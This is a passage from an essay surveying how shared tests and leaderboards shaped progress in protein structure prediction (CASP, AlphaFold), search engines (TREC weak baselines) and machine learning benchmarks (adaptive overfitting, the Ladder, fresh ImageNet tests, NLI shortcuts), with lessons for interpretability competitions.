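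The results were so good that the assessors became suspicious. In an online meeting that August, one of them, Nick Grishin, remarked that group 427 had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory was able to test this. It had X-ray data for a protein from a microbe's cell membrane but had failed for almost a decade to determine the structure from them, so there was no structure to leak. X-ray data lack information that a researcher can recover from a sufficiently accurate prediction of the protein's shape. Using the predictions from group 427, which was AlphaFold 2, the laboratory solved the structure readily. Other groups' predictions had the overall fold about right, scoring around 55 against AlphaFold 2's 80 or so, but their local errors made them poor starting points.

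This episode is stronger evidence than the ranking because it ruled out a leak and tested the prediction in a task that the scoring formula did not cover. An interpretability competition could include a similar test, such as using a winning explanation to fix a fault that nobody had been able to fix.

By the 2020 round, some predictions were so accurate that the organisers could no longer assume a mismatch between prediction and measurement was the predictor's fault. For one protein measured by NMR, the best prediction fit the raw experimental data better than the official structure did. In seven other cases, an assessor examined 105 amino acids where good predictions differed from the crystal structure and found that 64 were close to a point where neighbouring molecules in the crystal touched. The crystal had probably bent the protein there, and the prediction may have been closer to its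 shape in a living cell.

### What CASP contributed

UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold* credits CASP with a pivotal role in both developing and validating AlphaFold. The centre hosts CASP, so the credit is unsurprising, but the claim about validation is right. Without CASP, DeepMind would have announced results on proteins it had chosen itself, in a field with a history of postdiction, and the argument over whether to believe them could have lasted years.

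The claim about development is only partly right. AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive more than twenty years older than CASP. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* describes the archive as enabling the rapid evolution of structure prediction. The alignments of related proteins came from sequence databases that had grown exponentially as sequencing became cheap. Lupas and colleagues put the public cost of producing the necessary data at many billions of dollars. Attention, the mechanism AlphaFold 2 used to focus on particular sequences, came from language processing. DeepMind supplied a dedicated team and Google's computing power, which few university groups could match.

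A recent test of general-purpose AI also indicates how much the data matter. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave AI coding agents a fixed time to predict structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they could not.

CASP did help in ways that are easy to miss in the scores, such as by attracting DeepMind. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (August 2026), CASP's founder, Moult, says that the company picked the problem because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. This is his recollection, not DeepMind's own account, but it is plausible and suggests that a trustworthy test can attract people with resources the field lacks.

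CASP probably also helped ideas to spread. By 2020 other groups had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, and automatic servers roughly matched the best results from two years earlier. After the 2018 round, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher outside DeepMind, had proposed training a single network to go from sequence to structure. Some copying was less productive. For the membrane protein that Lupas's laboratory supplied, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the output, sometimes with small changes, of the same public server run by the Chinese company Tencent.

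At least one of the organisers' assumptions about how to solve the problem appears to have been wrong. In 2008 they added a refinement category, in which groups try to improve a roughly correct structure. They believed that statistical methods would stop short of atomic accuracy and that only physical simulation could reach it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concede that AlphaFold 2's results suggest this assumption was incorrect. In 2020 no refinement method improved many more than half of its starting structures, and none came near the accuracy of the structures AlphaFold 2 had predicted directly. The category did no obvious harm, but groups had spent twelve years competing at a step that AlphaFold 2 did not need.

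CASP went fourteen years without much progress on its central problem, which suggests that a good competition was not enough to produce the breakthrough. It may still have made the breakthrough happen sooner, though nobody can say by how much. Once the data and the networks were available, CASP gave DeepMind a reason to work on the problem and made the result credible to everyone else.

### CASP after AlphaFold 2

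Most shared tasks end or go stale when somebody solves them, but CASP's organisers changed the questions. For the 2022 round they dropped refinement, contact prediction and outside estimates of the accuracy of single-protein predictions. They added pilot categories for RNA structures, for the binding of small drug-like molecules (ligands) to proteins, and for molecules that switch between several shapes. That year entrants also adapted AlphaFold's methods to complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, and predictions of complexes became enormously more accurate.

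*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 round, in which 110 groups took part. Predictions of single proteins had hardly improved since 2022, probably because most were already as close as measurement error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the assessors' account of that category, reports that for every target, at least one group predicted the fold correctly. Progress in other categories seemed to have stalled. For complexes, the organisers score how well a prediction identifies which amino acids touch between chains, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The median of the best scores was around 0.8. Antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult to predict, and results were poor for three of the eight such complexes.

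Almost every RNA submission was inaccurate unless a related structure was available as a template, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The organisers think the most likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures to learn from. It released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA may also be inherently harder to predict, and CASP has included it only since 2022, although a separate series called RNA-Puzzles had been running blind tests for years before. Still, the same kind of contest has so far led to much less progress where data is scarce, which supports the view that data was the main reason for the success with proteins.

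The ligand results depended on the threshold for success. Researchers in that field usually count a predicted position as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms of the measured one. The organisers doubt that this would satisfy a chemist choosing the next compound to make, and suggest 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, beat every entrant when the organisers ran it as a control. Its median error was just over 1 ångström, so about half of its predictions met the stricter standard. Most of these test cases resembled structures already in the archive, and other work has found that accuracy falls steeply on dissimilar ones.

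For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers looked for targets that existing methods could not handle, and told laboratories that a structure was probably not worth submitting if AlphaFold 3 could predict it well. This keeps the contest useful, but it means scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier rounds, because a test built from the current leader's failures gets harder each time the leader improves. During the season, CASP listed 269 registered groups, 74 of them servers, which suggests that people still wanted to take part even though the original problem was nearly solved.

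The conference opened in Rome at the end of November, and the first results to emerge were rankings. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists several first places for a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. The team ranked first on single proteins, on complexes overall and on immune complexes, which the organisers had singled out as a major failure of current methods. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks among their candidates. The report relies on the team's account and gives no accuracy scores, so the team could have won the immune category with predictions that are still poor.

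CASP has a strong reputation but less secure funding. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists an award of $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025. In 2026 CASP's site still named one of the NIH's institutes as its sponsor. The record covers only one year's award and doesn't show whether the NIH later renewed the grant or who paid for the 2026 round. The sum is small for what it supports because other laboratories pay to measure the structures, which is the expensive part. Organisers of an interpretability competition would have no such laboratories to rely on.

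### Predicting a structure without explaining folding

The "protein folding problem" includes at least two questions. The first is what shape a given sequence ends up in. The second is how it gets there, including which parts form first, what forces drive the process and why the chain does not get stuck in one of the many wrong shapes. CASP scores predictions of the final shape, which AlphaFold 2 predicts accurately for most single proteins. Its output is a set of coordinates with an estimate of their reliability, and does not show how the protein folds into that shape.

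AlphaFold 2 starts from an alignment of a protein's evolutionary relatives, whereas the protein itself folds without that information. This dependence on relatives can be a weakness, as it is with antibodies. An antibody and its target did not evolve together, so there are no matched mutations across the boundary between them, and the organisers think this is why such complexes are so hard to predict. The network may also have learned some general physics. In 2024 accuracy depended only slightly on how many relatives a protein had, although the targets included very few proteins with almost no relatives.

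Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the complaint that a solution should bring understanding. They also list what AlphaFold 2 left out, including how a protein reaches its folded shape and how it changes when conditions or binding partners change, and conclude that it was only a first step. They wonder whether the problem was too hard for human minds, and suspect that training the whole network at once worked partly because it removed human bias. If so, the field reached its goal by giving up the kind of insight many of its members had expected to need.

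This trade-off suited structural biology, because a correct structure is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the program found it, though it is not useful for everything. In the 2024 round, entrants also had to predict how strongly various compounds would bind to a protein. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured strengths was 0.42, which means that the predictions put about 71% of pairs of compounds in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave everyone the measured structures and let them try again, so even a perfect score on structure would not have been enough to predict binding strength well.

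Interpretability researchers cannot so easily accept accurate predictions without an explanation, because the explanation is what they are trying to produce. Suppose a competition scored entrants on predicting how a language model's answers change when someone overwrites parts of its activations. With enough examples, a team could win by training a second network to make those predictions, just as DeepMind trained a network on known protein structures. The predictions might be excellent and even useful for monitoring the model, but the team would then have two networks it did not understand, and the score would not reflect that.

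## Reviews of published results: whether reported gains add up

Most research on search engines happens outside any contest. A researcher with a new ranking method downloads one of TREC's old collections, runs the new method and an existing engine (the baseline) on it, and publishes the difference. By 2008 conferences had accepted many such papers, most of which reported a gain. Four researchers at the University of Melbourne, including Zobel, who had tested TREC's pooling, then checked whether these gains had led to better search engines and found little evidence that they had.

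### A decade of papers

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) surveyed papers that reported scores for ordinary document ranking on TREC collections. The papers came from SIGIR, the main retrieval conference, between 1998 and 2008, and from CIKM, another important one, between 2004 and 2008. *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues on the same survey, counts 108 such papers, 90 of which aimed to improve the quality of results. For each paper, the group recorded the scores of the baseline and the new method, and plotted both by year.

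Scores on any one collection showed no clear trend over the decade, though they would have climbed if the gains had accumulated. Even in 2008, many new results were below the median entry in the original contest ten years earlier. Only three papers reported a score above the best automatic entry (one that ran without human help). The later researchers also had an advantage over the contest entrants, because they had access to the relevance judgements. On the 1998 collection, a free search engine called Terrier scored 0.248 in mean average precision, which beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

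The papers were also hard to compare with each other. The 108 papers in the survey drew on only 11 base collections, but they split and recombined these into 83 different collections.

Entries in the contest itself may also have stopped improving. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) ran five public search engines, in 17 configurations, on nine TREC collections from 1994 to 2005. Because the engines stayed the same, the researchers could compare each year's original entries against them. Relative to these engines, neither the typical entries nor the best ones had improved. This roughly agrees with Cornell's reruns of SMART, which also suggest that most of the progress came early.

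### How real gains can add up to nothing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best engine in a 1999 contest scored 0.30 on some collection, and that a simple engine anyone can download scores 0.22. Over the next ten years, five papers each add one new idea to the simple engine and raise its score by 10%, to 0.242. Each gain may be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. But every paper started from 0.22, and nobody has built an engine that combines the five ideas, so the best score is still the 0.30 from 1999. Someone who only counted the papers might wrongly expect the field to have reached 0.22 × 1.1⁵, or about 0.35.

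Combining the five ideas might not give 0.35 either. It would if each idea fixed a different fault. But if all five find documents that use a synonym of the search term, the first one produces most of the gain and the rest add almost nothing. The 1999 winner may already handle synonyms, in which case none of the five would improve it. Researchers call gains additive if they persist when someone combines the methods or applies them to a strong engine.

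The Melbourne group tested this on one engine by switching standard techniques on and off. The gains were additive on average, but the benefit of each technique depended on which others were running.

### The 2016 re-examination

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer, Sanderson and colleagues argued that readers had taken the plateau too literally. The plots compared every paper with the best contest entry, which had commonly used the full text of each topic. Many later papers had used only the topic's title, a few keywords long, which makes the task harder. Published results had beaten the best title-only entry more than once, and on two collections most of them had. So there was some progress, although many papers still used weak baselines.

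In their own experiments, gains added up less than in the Melbourne group's. They applied nine diversification techniques to each of 71 entries from TREC's web search contests of 2009 to 2011. These techniques reorder the results to cover several aspects of a query, and none of the entries seemed to use one already. They then grouped the entries as weak, medium or strong by original score.

One technique used the organisers' list of each query's subtopics, which no real search engine would have. It significantly improved 18 of the 19 weak entries, 25 of the 42 medium ones and 1 of the 10 strong ones. Another technique, borrowed from financial portfolio theory, did not need this list. It improved 6 of the weak entries and none of the strong ones, and it made 4 of the strong ones significantly worse. The strong entries still had room to improve, since an ideal reordering of the same documents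 scored well above what the techniques achieved. A separate set of 30 entries, from a contest on searching short social media posts, showed a similar pattern.

Kharazmi and colleagues found that even testing a technique on many weak baselines at once could at best suggest that it would not harm a strong engine. They also looked at seven SIGIR papers that had proposed or improved diversification methods, and none had used a baseline from the strong group.

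### Neural networks against a tuned older method

By 2018 many papers were reporting that neural networks improved document ranking. In December of that year Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argued in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* that some of the reported progress might be an illusion. He compared the results of two recent papers, which he did not name, with those of an older method he had tuned carefully, BM25 with query expansion. Query expansion adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. The comparison used Robust04, a collection of about 250 topics from a 2004 TREC track.

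The best network in one paper scored 0.2971, and Lin's tuned older method scored 0.2973. In the other paper, the best network scored 0.272, and the older method scored 0.296 to 0.299, depending on how Lin tuned it. He suspected that most researchers put less effort into tuning the baseline than their own method, because a better baseline makes their contribution look smaller. Lin picked the two papers himself, and he acknowledged that they could not show how common the problem was.

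Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, with Lin as a co-author, did the counting. They collected 109 papers with usable scores on Robust04, most of them published between 2005 and 2018:

| Papers | Number of 109 |
|---|---|
| Baseline below the median 2004 contest entry (0.258) | 36 |
| Best new result also below that median | 25 |
| Best new result below untuned BM25 with query expansion | 65 |
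| Best new result above the top 2004 entry (0.333) | 6 |

The highest score, 0.3686, came from a 2009 paper on merging several rankings into one. Yang and colleagues point out that some of the 109 papers were about speed or theory and were not attempts to get a high score, but that does not explain why so many had a baseline below the median.

They then tested additivity directly by using five neural networks to reorder the results of the tuned older method. Each document's final score was a weighted mix of the network's score and the older method's. Only one network, DRMM, gave a significant improvement, from 0.303 to 0.315. This was a 4% gain over a strong baseline, whereas DRMM's own paper had reported a 9% gain over a weak one, from 0.255 to 0.279, although the two set-ups were not identical.

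All five networks came from a single toolkit, and a poor implementation could have hurt their results. This is less of a worry now because Yates and colleagues later got the same result with different code and more networks. But tuning may matter more than these experiments allowed for. Yang and colleagues mention that Akcay and colleagues found additive gains from diversification in 2017, after tuning the parameters better.

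### What pretrained models changed

Lin's criticism was out of date within weeks. BERT, a language model released in October 2018, had learned from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained to search. In January 2019 Nogueira and Cho applied it to MS MARCO, a collection Microsoft had built from real Bing search queries, with a public leaderboard and hidden test answers. The leaderboard gave each query a score of 1 if the first correct passage ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 if it ranked lower.

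*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin co-wrote, gives the scores. Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 0.165. The best neural network as of 2 January scored 0.281, and five days later BERT scored 0.359. At least two other teams confirmed the result within a few weeks. Lin took back his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), an essay he wrote a year after the first.

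Pretraining was only part of the change. The network that scored 0.281 was of the older kind and was already far ahead of BM25. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that some neural methods reproduced their claimed gains on the leaderboard once the dataset was released. MS MARCO offered about half a million training queries, compared with Robust04's 250 topics. The leaderboard's baseline was also a little weak. It scored 0.167 on the public development queries, while Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, got 0.184 from a free version of BM25 with default settings. That difference is far too small to explain BERT's lead.

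TREC's Deep Learning track, which began in 2019, was a stricter test. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers encouraged participants to enter strong traditional methods, including tuned BM25 with query expansion. The test was blind, as usual at TREC. The best system with a pretrained model beat the best traditional one by 29.4% on whole documents and 37.4% on passages. Neural networks without pretraining won by 14.8% and 23.7%, respectively.

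Each task had only 43 test queries, and some groups had probably practised on the similar MS MARCO passage leaderboard. The next year the organisers invited a wider variety of traditional entries to give them a better chance, but *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports a similar pattern. Pretrained models of this type led for four years. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems that prompted large language models overtook them in the track's last round.

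### Was the ceiling in the test collections?

One defence of the flat decade is that the old collections could not register further improvement. In *Ad Hoc IR* (2011), Trotman and Keeler used collections in which a second person had judged some of the same topics. They scored the documents the second person marked relevant against the first person's judgements, as if a search engine had returned them. People disagree about relevance, so these scores fell well short of perfect. BM25 often scored within the human range, and Trotman and Keeler concluded that there was little room left for improvement. Some of their comparisons used very few topics, in one case only four. On one TREC collection the second judges scored much better than BM25, which Trotman and Keeler attributed to how those judges' documents had been chosen.

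Scores on Robust04 could in fact still improve. Nogueira and colleagues trained T5, another pretrained model, only on MS MARCO and ran it on Robust04, where it scored 0.384, above the 2009 record. T5 was given a full sentence describing each topic, and many earlier systems were not, so this may explain part of its lead. A result in Lin's 2018 article had already suggested that higher scores were possible. When he chose the best settings of the older method separately for each topic, which requires knowing the answers, its score rose from 0.302 to 0.440.

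Zobel's reassuring tests of pooling covered only 1990s search engines, and the old pools could still have been biased against neural ones. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) lists this bias and a lack of training data as two possible reasons why neural gains reached retrieval so late. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested for this bias on the 1999 collection. They ran three systems based on pretrained models and two versions of BM25, pooled the results with old entries that had never been in a pool, and had TREC's assessors judge the 3,842 previously unjudged documents. Only 158 were relevant. Adding the new judgments left the ranking of 134 systems almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.993 between the old order and the new.

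This supports the fairness of a collection with unusually deep pools, but collections with shallower pools may be less fair. The best of the three neural systems, which nobody had tuned for the collection, scored 0.273 and came 52nd, while the best automatic entry from 1999 had scored 0.330. A BERT paper whose only baseline was plain BM25, which scored 0.252, could have reported a respectable gain.

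The old collections could therefore measure a better engine, but with 50 to 250 topics each, they were probably too small to train one from scratch. Lin co-wrote the papers on T5 and on the 1999 collection, so he contributed to both the criticism and much of the evidence that answered it.

### The missing record

Weak baselines persisted partly because researchers were using old test collections outside the live contest. In a TREC round, the organisers rank all entries together, so a poor search engine is easy to spot, whereas researchers working outside the contest choose their own collection and baseline. This explains how papers could keep reporting gains, but not why search engines stopped improving, since the contest entries had stopped improving too.

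The field also had no common record of the best results. TREC published the top score each year, but few authors or reviewers looked it up, and surveys of the test collections did not list the best scores. Kharazmi and colleagues contrast this with speech recognition, where researchers charted progress over many years, and with MIREX, an evaluation campaign for music retrieval. MIREX's charts showed that scores on some tasks had stopped improving, and researchers moved on to other problems.

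The lack of a common record made stagnation easy to miss, but probably did not cause the stagnation. Armstrong and colleagues found one task, on a 2003 web collection, where published scores did keep rising, even though those papers came from the same conferences and also had no common record.

The Melbourne group created evaluatIR, an online database where researchers could upload their results and compare them with everyone else's. The group foresaw that few new methods would look competitive and that papers describing them might be rejected. Lin reports that the database never caught on. He sees a collective action problem, because a researcher who adopts a harder baseline alone will publish less than colleagues who don't. He proposed that conference chairs ban weak baselines and that the field build a leaderboard that runs submitted code on hidden test data.

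Lin thought that language processing handled this better. Authors in that field usually copy the results table from the best previous paper and add their own row, which creates a leaderboard even where nobody runs one. A paper that left out the best earlier result would stand out, and Lin doubted that it would pass review. This is plausible, but he gives no count of baselines in language processing to compare with the retrieval surveys. MS MARCO can't settle the matter, because the leaderboard, the training data and the pretrained models arrived at nearly the same time. The leaderboard's clearest benefit was letting everyone see within days how far BERT was ahead of the best earlier system.

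Interpretability papers that compare methods through ad hoc evaluations, as Mueller and colleagues describe, are in much the same position as those 108 papers. A public record of results that included well-tuned older methods would show whether a new method beat the best one available or only a convenient one. It would not supply whatever the field lacks to make better methods, which in retrieval was training data.

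Leaderboards also make small differences look important. In *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021) found that people announcing a new top entry on leaderboards such as MS MARCO's almost never checked whether its lead was statistically significant.

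## Overfitting to a shared test: theory and fresh-test experiments

A method can score well without being better. It may top a leaderboard by luck or through adaptive overfitting, which shows up as a drop in scores on fresh items. It may also learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answers throughout the test without the skill the test should measure. Fresh items made the same way contain the same pattern, so a score that depends on a shortcut does not drop.

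### Chance and the best of many attempts

Suppose 100 people guess at random on a test of 50 yes-or-no questions. On average they get half right. The standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread around that average, is

standard deviation = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of questions. With 50 questions this is 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best guesser can expect around 68%. With 1,000 questions the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, and the best guesser gets about 54%.

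Entering more methods does surprisingly little further harm as long as nobody reacts to the scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound. If researchers choose k methods before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

On a test of 10,000 items, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of 100 methods all lie within 2.0 points of their true values. For 10,000 methods, the margin is 2.5 points.

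The bound stops applying once people use earlier scores to choose their next method. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits k random sets of answers, keeps the sets that scored above half, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these sets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 100 random entries on the 50-question test, the vote should score about 80%, compared with 68% for the best single entry. On a 1,000-question test it should score about 57%, and on fresh questions it should fall back to 50%. Ignoring constants, the attack inflates the score by √(k/n), while picking the best of k methods chosen in advance inflates it by only √(log k / n).

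Researchers can do much the same thing innocently, by trying many small changes and combining the ones that raised the score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who works this way. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so the attributes could not predict the label. Half the records went into a training set and half into a holdout, which is data set aside for checking. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored more than 63% accuracy on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%.

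### Leaderboards that reveal less

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst requests a quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout. If the two values roughly agree, it returns the training value, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with a little random noise. The analyst therefore learns about the holdout only when overfitting has already begun. After Thresholdout has returned a fixed number of holdout values, it stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the threshold the researchers had set, while the ordinary holdout's was off by 13.

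Any such scheme has limits. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a paper on leaderboards, cites proofs that no efficient algorithm with n test items can give valid answers to more than about n² questions if each question may depend on earlier answers.

 

Blum and Hardt got around this limit by asking for less. A competition does not need an accurate score for every entry, only for the best one so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, works as follows:

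1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 percentage point.
2. A participant submits an entry, and the organiser computes its error rate on the hidden items.
3. If that error is lower than the participant's best published error by more than the step size, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again.

Suppose a leaderboard has 1-point steps and a participant's best published error is 20%. An entry with an error of 19.4% leaves the published error unchanged, and the participant learns only that the entry did not improve on it by a full point. An entry with an error of 18.7% is published as 19%. Since errors lie between 0 and 100%, the leaderboard can change only about 100 times per participant, regardless of the number of entries. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k entries and n test examples, the published best score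 is off by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a huge number of entries adds little error.

They also designed a version that sets the step size from the data. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, a leaderboard like the one on the competition platform Kaggle, which reported scores to five decimal places, gave a badly inflated score. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance. When they reran a real Kaggle contest with the Ladder, using 1,785 usable entries, the only change to the final top ten was that sixth and eighth place swapped. That contest had little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulation and the proof.

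The protection weakens in situations that an interpretability competition might face. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when the test set is small.

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that reporting many scores at once also helps an attacker. An entry that is no better overall can still set a record on some mix of tasks, so more entries reveal something about the hidden items. They attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average.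 When it revealed the per-task scores of each entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks, the average was 95%. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Fresh tests for old benchmarks

By 2019 researchers had been competing on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, for almost a decade. They had routinely chosen settings based on scores on the same images, which the theory warns against. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images to see what damage this had done. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave labellers the original instructions.

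Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. But old and new models lost similar amounts:

| Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (older than deep learning) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (best on the original images) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Each point of improvement on the original images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, so later models tended to lose less than earlier ones. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost the most, because their developers had learned from all the earlier results. The rankings mostly held, although PNASNet slipped to third. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that more groups had the resources to tune on, each point of improvement corresponded to about 1.7 points on new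 images.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they picked only the easiest images from their candidate pool, the models' accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. Their comparison could not detect inflation that affected every model equally, but it is strong evidence against overfitting that built up over the years.

Participants in Kaggle competitions submit answers for all the test items but see scores only for a public part, and the private part decides the final ranking. The two parts usually come from one random split, so comparing their scores gives a cleaner test of overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

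The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points and was about as likely to favour the public score as the private one. Among the top tenth of entries in the four most popular competitions, the overall trend differed from equal public and private scores by only about 1 point, even though one of the four had drawn 35,247 submissions. But finer statistical tests found larger gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

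Five competitions had much larger gaps, and all five had unusual data. One had a public test of only 90 items, and another had a split that was not random. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so it had far fewer independent items than that. An interpretability benchmark with thousands of prompts but only a few models could have the same weakness. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

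Kaggle participants have a reason not to chase the public score because they know the private one decides who wins. The ImageNet researchers had no such reason, but they did not seem to overfit much either. Blum and Hardt had already offered the explanation that people who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Allouah and Duchi's results suggest that this explanation applies better to benchmarks with a single score than to those with many.

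Recent experiments on deliberate misuse of the test are also fairly reassuring. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each type of model, they repeatedly tried 30 combinations of training settings and compared choosing the best by its score on separate validation data with choosing it by its score on the test itself. Choosing on the test inflated the scores, but usually by little compared with other sources of chance variation, and the rankings barely changed when everyone did it. The comparison is unfair if only some entrants tune on the test, just as it is if only the new method is carefully tuned. A determined competitor could also try many more than 30 combinations.

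### Shortcuts in language tests

Language processing provides the clearest examples of shortcuts. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. To build the large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second sentence for each case. Workers often used words like "nobody" or "never" to write contradictions.

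Gururangan and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) how much these habits revealed about the correct answers. They trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence, so it could not judge how the two were related. It was right on about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI, two popular datasets. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about a third of the time. A fresh batch of sentences from the same workers would have contained the same clues.

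Catching a model using a shortcut requires test items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote such items for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models treated shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, so they wrote pairs like "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's ordinary test but was right on less than a fifth of these pairs, which is worse than guessing.

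MultiNLI was one of the nine tasks in GLUE, a 2018 benchmark meant to measure general language understanding. The best systems passed GLUE's estimate of human performance in about a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019, and systems passed its human estimate by early 2021. Much of this progress was real, since pretrained models also improved on tasks like search. But passing the human estimate did not mean that a system understood sentences as people do, because people were not relying on the giveaways.

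GLUE kept its test labels on a private server. Fregonara and colleagues point out that this led many researchers to tune and report on the public development items instead. Keeping the labels private could limit tuning to the test items, but it didn't remove the effects of the crowd workers' habits, which were present in both the public and private items.

### Training data nobody can check

Language models now learn from internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised the answers will do worse on fresh questions, so contamination resembles an extreme form of adaptive overfitting. Keeping the test private prevents contamination.

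Practice on similar material is harder to deal with. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper and the Kaggle study, discusses this in his book on why benchmarks work, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an introductory essay of the same title, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he compares this to an exam in which a worse student has crammed harder. New questions would not help, because the cramming works on those too. He suggests giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose this as a remedy for language benchmarks that rank the same models in contradictory orders, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills.

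Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but thinks they worked in the ImageNet years because model rankings carried over to other datasets even when accuracies did not. When researchers trained the main models of that period on a deliberately different set of noisy web images, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He does not expect the same stability from benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

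### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

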